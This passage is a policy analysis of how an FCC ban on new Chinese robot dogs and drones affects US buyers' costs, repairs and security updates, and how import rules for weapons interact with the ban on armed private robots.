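A private buyer in the US can still get a Chinese robot dog if the FCC authorised the model before the ban. The ban's effect should grow as makers replace those models with new ones that can't enter the US. Chen (2026) reported in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese companies were unsure whether their future products could reach the US at all.

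There seems to be no good estimate yet of how the ban has changed prices. The extra cost to a buyer might be as high as the gap between a $1,600 Go2 and a $75,000 Spot. Keeping 50 robots on duty takes 100 robots, which would cost $32,000 a year for Go2s or $1.5 million for Spots if they last five years. With one operator for every five robots, staff would cost about another $2.8 million a year, so choosing Spots would raise the total by a little over half.

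That comparison exaggerates the effect on a serious guard force, because a Go2 is too small for much of the work and new American companies may offer something between the two. A billionaire could easily pay the difference, but a homeowner who wanted one robot to patrol the garden would be much more likely to give up.

Repairing a foreign robot should be easier than buying a new one. Unlike the drone entry, the robot entry doesn't list components separately, so owners can still import a replacement motor or battery. But if the FCC lets its waiver expire in 2029, older foreign robots could stop receiving security fixes. Owners most worried about hacking would then have a strong reason to replace them with American robots.

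Until January 2028, the December 2025 entry exempts drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those with enough American content. Toy drones are also exempt. A school or company that wants a new professional drone will increasingly have to buy from American makers such as Skydio. Axon now controls Skydio's sales to public-safety agencies.

### What import rules do about weapons

The FCC's definition doesn't mention weapons, so the Covered List can include an unarmed lawn mower from Sweden but not an American-made robot with a flamethrower. Foreign weapons need separate permission, and the federal firearms agency keeps its own list of weapons for permanent import, according to the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The FCC decides whether a new foreign robot can enter the country and the firearms agency decides whether a foreign gun can, so neither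 necessarily considers the two together.

The ban may still make armed robots somewhat rarer by changing who sells them. Buyers who move from Unitree to Boston Dynamics will find it harder to arm a robot and keep it running, because Boston Dynamics screens its customers and can revoke their software. This benefit depends on the new American makers having similar rules, which the FCC's decision does not require.

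The robot ban could also make a force of armed robots more dependable for its owner. Officials want to keep out robots that a foreign government could take over, and an owner who fears losing control of his guards also wants robots that outsiders can't take over. If the policy works, it will produce American robots with fewer hidden connections and better security, whoever owns them.

The Pentagon could use conditional approval to reduce the risk that private buyers will arm robots, for example by requiring foreign makers to refuse repairs and updates to customers who do so. None of the published requirements appears to do this. Such a requirement would not apply to American makers, so Throwflame could still mount its next flamethrower on an American robot.
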